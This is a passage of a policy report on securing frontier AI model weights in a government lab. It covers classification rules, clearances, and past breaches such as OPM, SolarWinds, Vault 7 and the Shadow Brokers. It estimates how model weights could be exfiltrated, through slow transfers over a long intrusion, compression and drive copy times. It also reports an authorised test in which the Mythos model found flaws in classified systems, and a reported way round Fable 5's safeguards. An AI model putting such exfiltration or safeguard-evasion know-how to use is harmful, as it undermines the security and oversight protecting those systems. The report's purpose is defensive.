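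The government could argue that it controls a company's weights if, for example, it had taken legal charge of the company's data centre. Using that argument against an unwilling company would be a large step, and courts might well reject it. Congress could also pass a law modelled on nuclear secrecy law. For now, the power to classify is an advantage of state ownership, or at least of government contracts.

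Britain classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Official covers nearly all routine government work, so a British state lab's weights would be classified from the start, and the lab would only have to choose the level. British criminal law depends less on who owns the weights. The National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for obtaining protected information for a foreign power, and 14 years for obtaining a company's trade secrets for one.

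### What the rules would require of a lab

Before the lab could hold classified weights, officials would have to inspect and approve the building. The strictest common type of approved facility is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. AI Frontiers describes SCIFs as having thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and zones where staff may not bring phones or fitness trackers. An AI project would need more than most SCIFs offer, including its own servers and a search for back doors in the equipment.

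Staff may not take classified information off official premises without permission, and officials may not take any with them when they leave their jobs. The order's penalties are administrative, ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and they apply to negligence as well as deliberate leaks. Criminal penalties come from other laws. Under the Espionage Act, mishandling national defence information can bring ten years in prison, and passing it to a foreign government can bring life or, in some cases, death. But stealing a company's trade secrets for a foreign government, as Linwei Ding did at Google, already carries up to 15 years, and a researcher who isn't deterred by that might not be deterred by a life sentence either. Classification may help more by letting the government punish carelessness before anything has gone missing.

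These rules cover only part of what RAND asks for at its highest security levels:

| What RAND asks for | What classification contributes |
|---|---|
| Guarded rooms that nobody enters unsupervised | Guards and controlled entry; constant supervision only if the lab adds it |
| Vetted staff, few of them with access | Clearances, need to know and special access programs |
| A completely isolated network for stored weights | Separation from the internet, though many classified networks link distant sites |
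| Trustworthy chips and suppliers | Some checks, on chips from the same commercial manufacturers |
| A hardware limit on outgoing data | Nothing specific |
| Weights that stay hidden while the chip uses them | Nothing specific |
| Outside teams that try to steal the weights | Testing at the agency's discretion |

Classification does most to secure people and buildings, which a company finds hardest to secure, and least to secure computer systems. For those systems, the order requires agencies to keep unauthorised people out and protect the integrity of the information, without specifying how. A lab could follow every rule and still have a network that would let an intruder send out two terabytes in an afternoon. Cleared employees have also stolen secrets from approved networks. The rules were written for documents, so a lab would have to add most of the protections specific to weights itself,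 as a company would.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

A government has already put a frontier company's weights on a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, all of which work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3. The work includes studying how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

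Venado must hold a usable copy of the weights, since the model runs on its own chips. The laboratory has published nothing about how it guards the weights, so the case is weak evidence about security. But it shows that a government can run a company's leading model on a classified machine within months of deciding to.

OpenAI was already selling access to o3 from ordinary data centres when Los Alamos made its announcement, so a thief who wanted the weights had no reason to try the laboratory first. The classified network mainly protected the scientists' questions and the model's answers, which could reveal a good deal about American warheads. Amazon's secret clouds provide much the same protection for Anthropic's Claude Gov. A state safety lab would be in a different position, because its classified copy of the weights might be the only one.

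It would also have to train the model. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which is plenty for running a model but a small fraction of what companies use to train one. Officials have long approved secure rooms and buildings that house a single supercomputer, but a classified data centre large enough for frontier training would be a much bigger job.

### What Mythos found on classified networks

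At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. Taken literally, the claim would destroy most of the case for putting weights on classified networks.

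The claim was second-hand, and Warner was arguing at the time for compulsory testing of new models. The break-in was also an authorised test. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, cites an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run it together. According to this official, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) also cites an official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

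The Economist helped spread the quotation. Its defence editor, Shashank Joshi, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports. Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats. The NSA declined to comment.

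Even on the weakest of these accounts, a capable AI model quickly found flaws in some highly secure government systems. Official approval of a network therefore doesn't mean the network is free of serious flaws, which any large collection of software can be expected to have. In the same month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) called updating and defending the government's national security systems essential.

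The test is much weaker evidence that a foreign service could have got in. Testers often start with access that an outsider would first have to gain, and nobody has said where these testers started. If they started inside a network with no outside connection, real attackers would have needed an insider, a compromised supplier or some other way in before they could use any of the flaws. The test also doesn't show that classified networks are less secure than companies' networks. Nobody has published the result of a similar test on OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mythos might have done just as well there.

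The government also learned about the flaws from its own testers and could start fixing them. The NSA's testers lost access to Mythos after the administration restricted it that month, according to the official cited by Defense One.

### Clearances and foreign-born researchers

A 1994 law, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), required the president to set procedures for access to classified information that bind every agency. President Clinton's resulting 1995 executive order reserves ordinary clearances for American citizens and allows foreigners only limited access in special cases.

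A standard background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. Investigators review the applicant's criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives, and some applicants must take a polygraph test. Monitoring continues after the check. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, told the magazine that the agency began watching trusted staff for unusual activity and requiring two people to approve risky tasks. Companies can copy the two-person rule more easily than the background check.

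A long wait for clearance is particularly damaging in AI. A researcher who accepts a job in January and gets a clearance in October may have missed a generation of models, and could have spent those months working at a company for more money. The lab could give new staff unclassified work in the meantime, as other agencies do, but the strongest candidates would have little reason to accept that arrangement.

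Citizenship and foreign ties probably matter more than the wait. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and says it might be impossible to complete checks on a large fraction of the people a national project would want. The estimate overstates the problem somewhat because it counts researchers worldwide by where they took their first degree, including many who work in China and would never apply. Some of the others are now American citizens, but they may still have parents or siblings in China, whom investigators treat as a possible means of pressure.

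Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the researchers a lab would like to hire can't get a clearance, and that half of the rest don't want a job with polygraphs, no phone and government pay. The lab then has to recruit from the remaining 30%. It could fill its posts, but its research would be weaker than that of a company that could hire anyone. The security gained is hard to estimate. Foreign intelligence services can more easily pressure someone whose family they can reach, so clearance rules probably exclude some people who would have become spies. But the rules also shut out a far larger number of trustworthy researchers, and they do little to stop citizens who spy for money or out of conviction.

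### The June 2026 directive

The Trump administration briefly imposed something like a citizenship rule on a company. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

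Anthropic understood that the directive came after officials heard of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, though the letter gave no details. The company considered the flaw minor and the directive a misunderstanding. The directive was not classification, and theft of weights was apparently not the reason for it, but the case still shows what happens when a frontier developer suddenly has to sort people by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed a way to establish their users' nationality.

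Helen Toner said that keeping foreign nationals away from the models was "essentially equivalent" to stopping all further AI research at an affected company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. That seems a little strong, since the American staff could have carried on. But research teams mix nationalities, and losing a few members can leave a team with no one who understands some part of the system.

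Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, also lost access to the new models, although allies kept the earlier Mythos Preview. After two weeks, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

A state lab would avoid the shock of sending foreign researchers home, because it would hire under its rules from the first day. It would still lose their contributions, though less visibly, because they would never have joined. A lab that wanted British or Canadian scientists to check its work would first need agreements with their governments.

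### Clearing only a small group

Sella Nevo's point that the strictest rules need to apply only to a small group also addresses much of this. He told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". A lab of 300 might give security clearances only to the 30 people who run the machines that hold the weights, while the others work in an ordinary office and send in their experiments.

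Letting researchers run experiments without seeing the weights would remove most of the staffing problem if the law allowed it, which it probably would. The executive order defines access as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. A researcher who sends in an experiment and gets back a graph doesn't learn the weights, so if the weights are the only secret, the researcher arguably has no access to anything classified.

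But the government might also classify what the model can do. If officials decided that its skill at finding software flaws was Top Secret, anyone who watched it work would need a clearance, and the small group of cleared people would grow to include the whole research staff. The lab would settle this in its classification guide, which specifies which elements of a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. A narrow guide, limited to the weights and a few dangerous abilities, would keep the group small. The people who approve the guide might prefer a broad one, since they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for slow research.

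The arrangement also slows the work, because someone has to check each experiment on its way in and each result on its way out. If each check takes a day, five experiments that each depend on the previous one take at least ten days, even if each needs only an hour of computing. A company researcher could finish all five the same day. The lab could speed up the checks by automating them, but its security would then depend on the checking software.

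A safety lab would also need a larger group than Nevo has in mind for a company, because so many of its researchers have to look inside the model. The lab could clear these researchers and let the rest work outside. But every uncleared researcher who can send code to the protected machines is still a possible route to the weights, and the lab would depend on the same technical controls as a company to block that route.

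### Findings that the lab could not share

If a state lab discovered that a common training method made models deceptive, classification could keep that finding from other developers who need it for years. Under Executive Order 13526, if an official can't name an earlier date for declassification, the default is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Ten years is a long time in AI. The transformer, the architecture behind most current frontier models, was introduced less than ten years ago, in 2017.

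The order gives science some protection. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. When only a small part of a document is secret, they should put it in a separate addendum if feasible, so the rest can circulate. A lab that followed these rules in good faith could publish most of its methods while withholding the weights and the most dangerous results.

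Officials often don't follow them that way. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, by Lauren Harper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls overclassification "rampant" and the system for releasing old secrets broken. Harper is concerned with public scrutiny of government, but officials see a problem too. The Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, made overclassification a focus of its work in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Appeals are unlikely to bring a quick release. ISOO reported that in August 2026 the panel that makes the final decisions had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of which had reached it because an agency missed its own time limits.

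Some AI testing is already becoming classified. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, led to the classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to International Business Times, the government body that vets models had recently been told to stop publishing its reports. There are good reasons to hide a list of unrepaired flaws or instructions for making a model more dangerous. Companies also withhold safety results, but they can quickly decide to release them, whereas a scientist at a state lab who published a classified result without permission could go to prison.

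The lab's staff would still be bound by these rules after a leak, because under the order classified information stays classified even after someone discloses it. If a thief posted the weights online, researchers everywhere could download and study them, but those at the lab would still need permission to discuss their own model.

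## Break-ins to government networks: the 2015 personnel office hack and later cases

Secrecy laws and approved buildings help only if the agency that owns the secrets also runs its computers well. American agencies have repeatedly lost valuable data to foreign hackers. One of the worst losses was at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources department. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had copied background files on 21.5 million people, many of whom held or had applied for security clearances.

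The main public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The committee's Republican staff wrote it about an agency in a Democratic administration, which may have made them harsher in assigning blame but is less likely to have affected the dates it gives.

### How the hackers took the files

Hackers first got into OPM's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM did not learn of the breach until 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, warned that data was leaving OPM's network. The two agencies decided to watch the intruder for a while to gather intelligence.

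Krebs on Security (2016), a journalist's blog, reports from the committee's account that a second hacker logged in on 7 May, while officials thought they were watching the only intruder. The hacker used a genuine login to pose as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks for OPM, then installed malicious software and a back door. An official timeline lists how the hacker got the login as unknown, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

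Meanwhile, the first hacker was getting close to the clearance files and had put software that records keystrokes on the computers of several database administrators. OPM decided it could wait no longer and removed the first hacker on 27 May, in an operation it called the "Big Bang". It believed the network was then clean, but the second hacker was still inside.

That hacker copied the background files in July and August 2014 and 4.2 million personnel records in December, and began taking fingerprints on 26 March 2015. OPM found the first sign of the intrusion on 15 April, when, CBS News reports, a contract employee traced outgoing data to an internet address. US-CERT loaded details of the incident into the government's intrusion-detection system, and eight days later it found traces of the December theft in four-month-old records of network traffic. By then the hacker had the fingerprints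 of 5.6 million people.

The second hacker had gone unnoticed for 343 days. The committee's staff concluded that two-factor authentication for remote logins would have stopped the hacker from getting back in. Federal agencies had long been required to have it, but OPM adopted it only in early 2015. Two-factor authentication is part of SL1, the lowest level on RAND's scale, so OPM did not meet even that level.

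According to the House Oversight Committee, OPM's managers ignored repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and did not give security enough resources. In November 2014, while the second hacker was inside the network, the inspector general reported that 11 major systems were running without valid security approval and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down, but OPM kept them running.

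### How the files help a spy recruiter

A foreign intelligence service that wants to recruit someone inside a secret project has to find a person with access and a reason to cooperate. The OPM files could make that search much shorter, because they showed which people the government had investigated for sensitive jobs and recorded gambling debts, drug use and mental health consultations.

The files also exposed CIA officers who weren't in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an American diplomat in Beijing with no OPM file might well be a CIA officer. According to Krebs on Security, the CIA withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy after the hack, mainly for this reason.

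A state lab would create new files of this kind. If thirty people run the machines that hold the weights, a foreign service that knows their names would want to know which of them is in debt or has parents abroad. Government investigators would have collected that information and would probably store it at another agency. The lab would therefore be exposed to break-ins at that agency, whose network it can't secure. A company that relies on private investigators is less exposed because they can't lawfully find out as much, although the government also has files on any of its staff who hold clearances.

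Vetting is still worthwhile. An investigator who learns of a large debt can keep the applicant away from the weights, and someone who has already told the government about past drug use is harder to blackmail with it. But vetting helps less if a foreign service can read the results.

Hackers could do more harm by altering the files than by reading them. A source in the intelligence world asked Krebs whether the intruders could have granted clearances to their own recruits, and Krebs had not heard a good answer. There is no public evidence that they did. A lab could reduce the risk by keeping its own list of approved staff off the vetting agency's network and checking it against the agency's records.

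### From stolen files to stolen weights

A critic could argue that a government that lost these files would also lose model weights, but only by assuming that the lab would be run like OPM, that weights are about as easy to steal as personnel files, and that a company would protect them better.

OPM was a civilian agency with old, unclassified systems that contractors could log into from outside, and it kept some of its records in a Department of the Interior data centre. A new lab could instead keep its weights on an air-gapped network, where someone in another country could not use a stolen contractor's password. If old technology was OPM's whole problem, the hack is weak evidence about the security of a modern lab.

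But the committee's staff called OPM's neglect of basic security "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. New equipment doesn't fix that failure, and it eventually becomes outdated too.

OPM's data did not get the money or attention needed to protect it, despite its value, and the same may well happen to model weights at a government lab. One likely reason is that most of the damage fell on others. The CIA had to withdraw officers and millions of people lost their privacy, while OPM could go on processing pensions and job applications. AI companies have the same incentive problem with their weights. State ownership solves this only if the officials who set the lab's security budget are accountable for the harm to the whole country, and the head of an agency with a fixed budget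 and a research programme to deliver may not be.

A safety lab's managers would know that the weights were their most valuable possession, whereas OPM's managers were mainly running a personnel service. But the lab could continue its research even if a spy copied the weights. OPM's inspector general could recommend shutting systems down but could not force the agency to do it. A lab would need an outside inspector with the power to stop a training run.

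Weights would be harder to steal than OPM's files if the lab limited outgoing data, but a long intrusion weakens that protection. In the 343 days that OPM's second intruder had, a hacker could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 at an average of only about 1.5 megabits per second, which is slower than most home broadband. A lab would therefore need a very low limit or monitoring that catches an intruder within weeks, and preferably both.

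The remaining assumption is that a company would do better. This is hard to test with the OPM hack because the hacker got in with a company's login, but later cases provide more evidence.

### Later break-ins

Foreign hackers, most of them apparently Chinese, have broken into federal networks many times since 2015. The table lists the better-known cases, and its last column includes only what officials or people familiar with the cases have made public.

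| Case | Way in | Time undetected | Known loss | Classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered software update | About nine months | Emails and other data; nine agencies entered | No known entry |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Forged logins, made with a stolen Microsoft key | About a month | About 60,000 State Department emails, and others | Not reached |
| Treasury, 2024 | Stolen key to a supplier's remote-support service | Up to three months | Unclassified documents | No known entry |
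| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaws in Microsoft software | Days | Nuclear security agency: a few systems affected | No known entry |
| Energy Department laboratories, entered in 2024 | Unknown flaw in an Ivanti device | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| CIA and other spy agencies, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Some unclassified information | Not reached |

In every case where the hackers' route is publicly known, they got in through a supplier's product or service. Their methods differed, and an air gap would have worked better against some than others.

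In the SolarWinds case, Russian hackers hid a back door in an update to software that organisations use to manage their networks. Customers installed it because it came from the real supplier. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said the victims included about 100 companies as well as the nine agencies. An air-gapped lab would also have to install updates, but this back door would have been far less useful there because it needed the internet to receive instructions from the hackers.

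The government was slow to recover. More than a year after the discovery, Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat who then chaired the House Oversight Committee, said there were still "significant gaps" in the government's ability to respond to advanced attacks (House Oversight Committee, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

### Microsoft's stolen key

The Exchange Online case allows the closest comparison between a company and a government. In May 2023, Chinese hackers began reading American officials' emails on Microsoft's servers, including those of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it. The board was a panel of government officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks.

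When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make passes that the system accepts as genuine. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together, they gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and, nine months later, still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

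The State Department detected the theft, which Microsoft had missed. On 15 June the department's security team saw unusual access to its email, and the next day an alarm the team had designed, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alarm relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The hackers had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks, so the department didn't prevent the loss, but it detected the theft within about a month, compared with eleven months for OPM. The two attacks were too different to show that federal agencies had improved in general.

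The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". The committee staff had concluded nearly the same about OPM. Microsoft had far more money and technical skill than OPM and sold security products, so those advantages evidently don't guarantee good security. The comparison also weakens the claim that OPM failed because it was a government agency.

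### Shared suppliers

In the Treasury case, hackers stole a key from BeyondTrust, a company whose software lets support staff operate employees' computers remotely. The key gave them access to Treasury workstations. BeyondTrust told the department about the theft on 8 December 2024. In March 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, over a series of attacks including this one, according to AFP's *Chinese hackers indicted in US for Treasury breach, other attacks* (2025).

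The attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, show that relying on a supplier can also protect an agency. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The department said the damage was small because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud version, which didn't have these flaws. In a 2023 breach, however, hackers had exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud.

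It is therefore hard to say whether these cases count against the government or against companies. The government was the victim in all of them and could have chosen its products more carefully, but companies wrote the software and held the keys.

A state lab would share many suppliers with AI companies but would have some choice over how much it depended on them. It would need network equipment and an operating system, but like a company, it could refuse remote support and keep email off the machines that hold the weights.

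### The laboratories and spy agencies in 2026

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department revealed a Chinese hacking campaign that had run since 2018. It centred on Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company with 17 employees as of 2025 that worked for Chinese military and civilian intelligence. The company ran one system that searched the internet for vulnerable devices and broke into them automatically, and another that hid the source of attacks by passing them through hijacked home routers and cameras.

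The victims included three of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Bureau, citing an FBI agent's affidavit, reports that the hackers got into them in September 2024 through a flaw in a device made by Ivanti. Apparently nobody outside the group knew about the flaw at the time. Samuel Hammond suggested the Energy Department as a home for the state's AI data centres, so these laboratories are probably the closest existing equivalent to a state safety lab. The affidavit doesn't name them, and they could include the nuclear weapons laboratories or be places that do mostly open science. There is no public sign that the hackers reached classified networks.

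News reports differ on how far the campaign got elsewhere. KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department*, a Reuters story, reports break-ins at the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. CNN's *U.S. says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* (2026) says the affidavit lists these four as "targeted" and the laboratories as "victims". CNN's reading seems more reliable, because at least some of the attacks failed. In August 2019 the hackers twice tried to exploit a known flaw in a device that protected a NASA server, but NASA had already installed the fix.

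The same group also attacked companies. In May 2024, days after the security firm Check Point disclosed a flaw in one of its products, the hackers used the flaw to steal settings and account information from more than 300 American organisations. They also used the Ivanti flaw that got them into the laboratories to break into an American manufacturer of security devices. The group doesn't seem to have found government networks or companies especially hard to break into. Prompt updates stopped it at NASA, but they could not have helped against a flaw that Ivanti hadn't yet fixed. An air gap can help whether or not a fix is available, because it keeps the vulnerable device disconnected from the weights.

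A firm with 17 employees supplied much of the equipment for this campaign, although other hackers and government clients also used its tools. By comparison, RAND's class 4 involves a hundred specialists. Automation lets a small team try many targets, and a state lab's public-facing network would be one of them.

In November 2026 hackers also got into a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence organisations use to analyse public information. The breach did not put classified material at risk, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026). A source cited in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also said that it did not affect classified systems. Donald Trump appeared to confirm a separate hack of the FBI's national crime database in the same month.

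On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several agencies, including "sensitive networks" that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). "Sensitive" doesn't necessarily mean classified, and the earlier reports suggest that at least the CIA system wasn't. The use of Artex is weak evidence of who was responsible, because a Chinese engineer made the tool publicly available in July, intending it for defence, and hackers have since used it in scores of attacks on businesses worldwide.

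These cases suggest that a lab should expect intruders on its ordinary office network. Even if the weights are stored elsewhere, intruders might find staff lists, building plans, supplier contracts and research notes there. OPM's first hacker took manuals that the committee's staff described as a roadmap to the agency's systems. Documents about a lab's protected network would similarly help a spy plan how to reach it, for instance through a technician or an equipment delivery.

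### Who has to disclose a break-in

Governments look worse than companies in the public record partly because governments have to disclose more. American agencies must tell Congress about major incidents, as OPM did in 2015. Committees can then hold hearings, demand documents and publish what they find.

Companies have fewer duties to disclose break-ins. American states require them to notify people whose personal data they lose, but model weights are not personal data. Publicly traded companies must disclose a break-in that would matter to investors, but they decide for themselves whether it would. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers theft of weights directly, but it requires companies to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, and theft by a spy might never visibly cause either. OpenAI had no obvious obligation to announce the 2023 theft from its internal messaging system.

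Differences in disclosure can badly distort a simple count of break-ins. Suppose that federal agencies and AI companies each suffer 20 serious break-ins and detect half of them. If the agencies disclose 80% of those they detect and the companies disclose 20%, the public learns of eight break-ins at agencies and two at companies. The federal government also has hundreds of agencies and far more computers than the few frontier AI companies, so it would have more break-ins even if each of its networks were just as secure as theirs.

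Agencies also conceal information about break-ins. The House Oversight Committee found that OPM misled the public about the damage and made false statements to Congress. When the committee asked for documents, OPM sent more than 175 pages of visitor logs, almost entirely blacked out. While Congress was investigating, OPM also returned a security contractor's device with the data deleted. CNN expects any official assessment of the damage from the Nanjing company's campaign to remain private. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reports that the Justice Department did not respond when asked which senators or committees the hackers had attacked.

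Microsoft was no more forthcoming. In September 2023 it published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got its key, and by November it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board recommended that cloud companies disclose incidents even when no rule requires them to. The public learned these details because an official body investigated a company, which rarely happens. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

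Secrecy also makes the table's last column less reassuring. An agency can announce that it has lost unclassified emails, but the details of a break-in to a classified network are likely to be classified. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and malicious software spread through both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. The deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, confirmed this publicly only in 2010, and attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency. The lack of similar publicly known cases since then may mean that classified networks have stayed secure, or that the government has kept any break-ins secret.

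Nobody can count the thefts that governments and companies never detected. These undetected thefts also bias the detection times in the table, because a break-in has a detection time only if someone finds it. If hackers spend a month in one network before anyone notices and are still hidden in another after five years, the record shows only one break-in, detected after a month.

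## Insiders: atomic spies and stolen hacking tools

An air gap would have hindered most of the hackers who broke into federal networks, but it can't stop an employee from copying files to a drive and walking out with it. A state lab with frontier weights would presumably model its security on that of the organisations governments guard most closely, so their record is the best evidence of how the lab would cope with such an employee. The CIA and the NSA have both lost collections of hacking tools, and the American atomic bomb project lost the design of the bomb. The hacking tools are the closer match to weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the originals and use them without repeating the work of building them.

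### The CIA's development network

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing leaked material about the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry that Senator Ron Wyden released in heavily redacted form in 2020, calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The task force couldn't be more precise because nobody had been monitoring what people did on the network.

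The tools were on DevLAN, a development network separate from the agency's main one. DevLAN was accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time. Yet its users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, most of the sensitive tools were not compartmentalized, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". Many AI researchers would want to work in a culture like that, so a safety lab could easily develop the same habits.

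The CIA had some warning about Joshua Schulte, the developer who took the files. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, the agency moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator powers to get back into a project he no longer worked on. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered that administrator powers be transferred from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one server. On 20 April, after the other developers had gone home, he used it to restore his old powers, break into the backups and copy the archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the material to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

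The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, more than ten months later. The CIA's task force wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The public record of insider theft therefore overrepresents people who wanted publicity.

RAND designed SL3 to stop a lone insider, and DevLAN fell well short of it. Anthropic's current controls on its weights, which include approval by a second person and a limit on outgoing data, are stronger on paper than the CIA's controls on its hacking tools were in 2016. The CIA's controls may have been weaker partly because Congress had not required intelligence agencies to meet the basic cybersecurity rules that apply to the rest of the government. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*, Wyden said lawmakers had expected these agencies to go well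 beyond the rules on their own, and he called the exemption a mistake. A secretive state lab might well ask for a similar exemption on similar grounds.

The lab would have far fewer people to watch than the CIA unit did. Developers edit hacking tools all day, so many of them need their own copies, but researchers can run experiments on weights without being able to copy them. The people who could copy the weights would still include administrators, a role Schulte had held.

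### Whether a weights file would have got out

The CIA's upper estimate of the stolen data, 34 terabytes, is about six times the size of Kimi K3, while its lower estimate, 180 gigabytes, is about 3% of the model's size. But a thief who could compress weights to a sixteenth of their size, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, could fit a model with a trillion weights into 125 gigabytes. Even the lower estimate is therefore large enough to hold some frontier models, if they compress that well.

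DevLAN also provides a rare real-world test of whether size protects a file. The finished versions of the tools were in a folder called Gold, which held several terabytes. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because its size made it harder to export. The folder was also better protected than the rest, so it is hard to say how much its size mattered.

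The size of a model's weights probably helps protect them mainly by making a thief stay longer, which raises the risk of being caught. An ordinary external hard drive that writes 150 megabytes per second would take 20 minutes to copy 180 gigabytes, but more than ten hours to copy Kimi K3. But a fast solid-state drive could copy Kimi K3 in under two hours, and someone who works night shifts in a data centre has longer than that. A lab would do better to remove the ports from its machines, or to restrict how fast they can write to any device, than to rely on the file's size.

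### The NSA's tools and their second owners

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA hacking tools and offered to auction them. According to *Ghost hackers* (2026), the auction was probably a ruse, because the group later published many of the tools anyway. The security expert Schneier (2017) dates the theft to 2013 in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* If that is right, the thief had the tools for three years before the public learned of the theft.

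There is still no public explanation of how the NSA lost the tools. A month after the announcement, Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report that investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Schneier thought a state was responsible, because criminals would have used the tools for profit instead of publishing them. After 15 months, investigators still didn't know whether they were looking for a hacker, an insider or both, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Ten years on, nobody has faced charges over the leak.

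The investigation did lead agents to Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. Prosecutors said that his house, shed and car contained up to 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was necessarily secret. Martin went to prison for keeping the material, but the government never showed that he had given any of it to anyone, and he seems to have been a hoarder. An employee who hoarded a lab's model weights would still put them at risk, because a copy kept at home would lack the lab's protection and a burglar or hacker could steal it.

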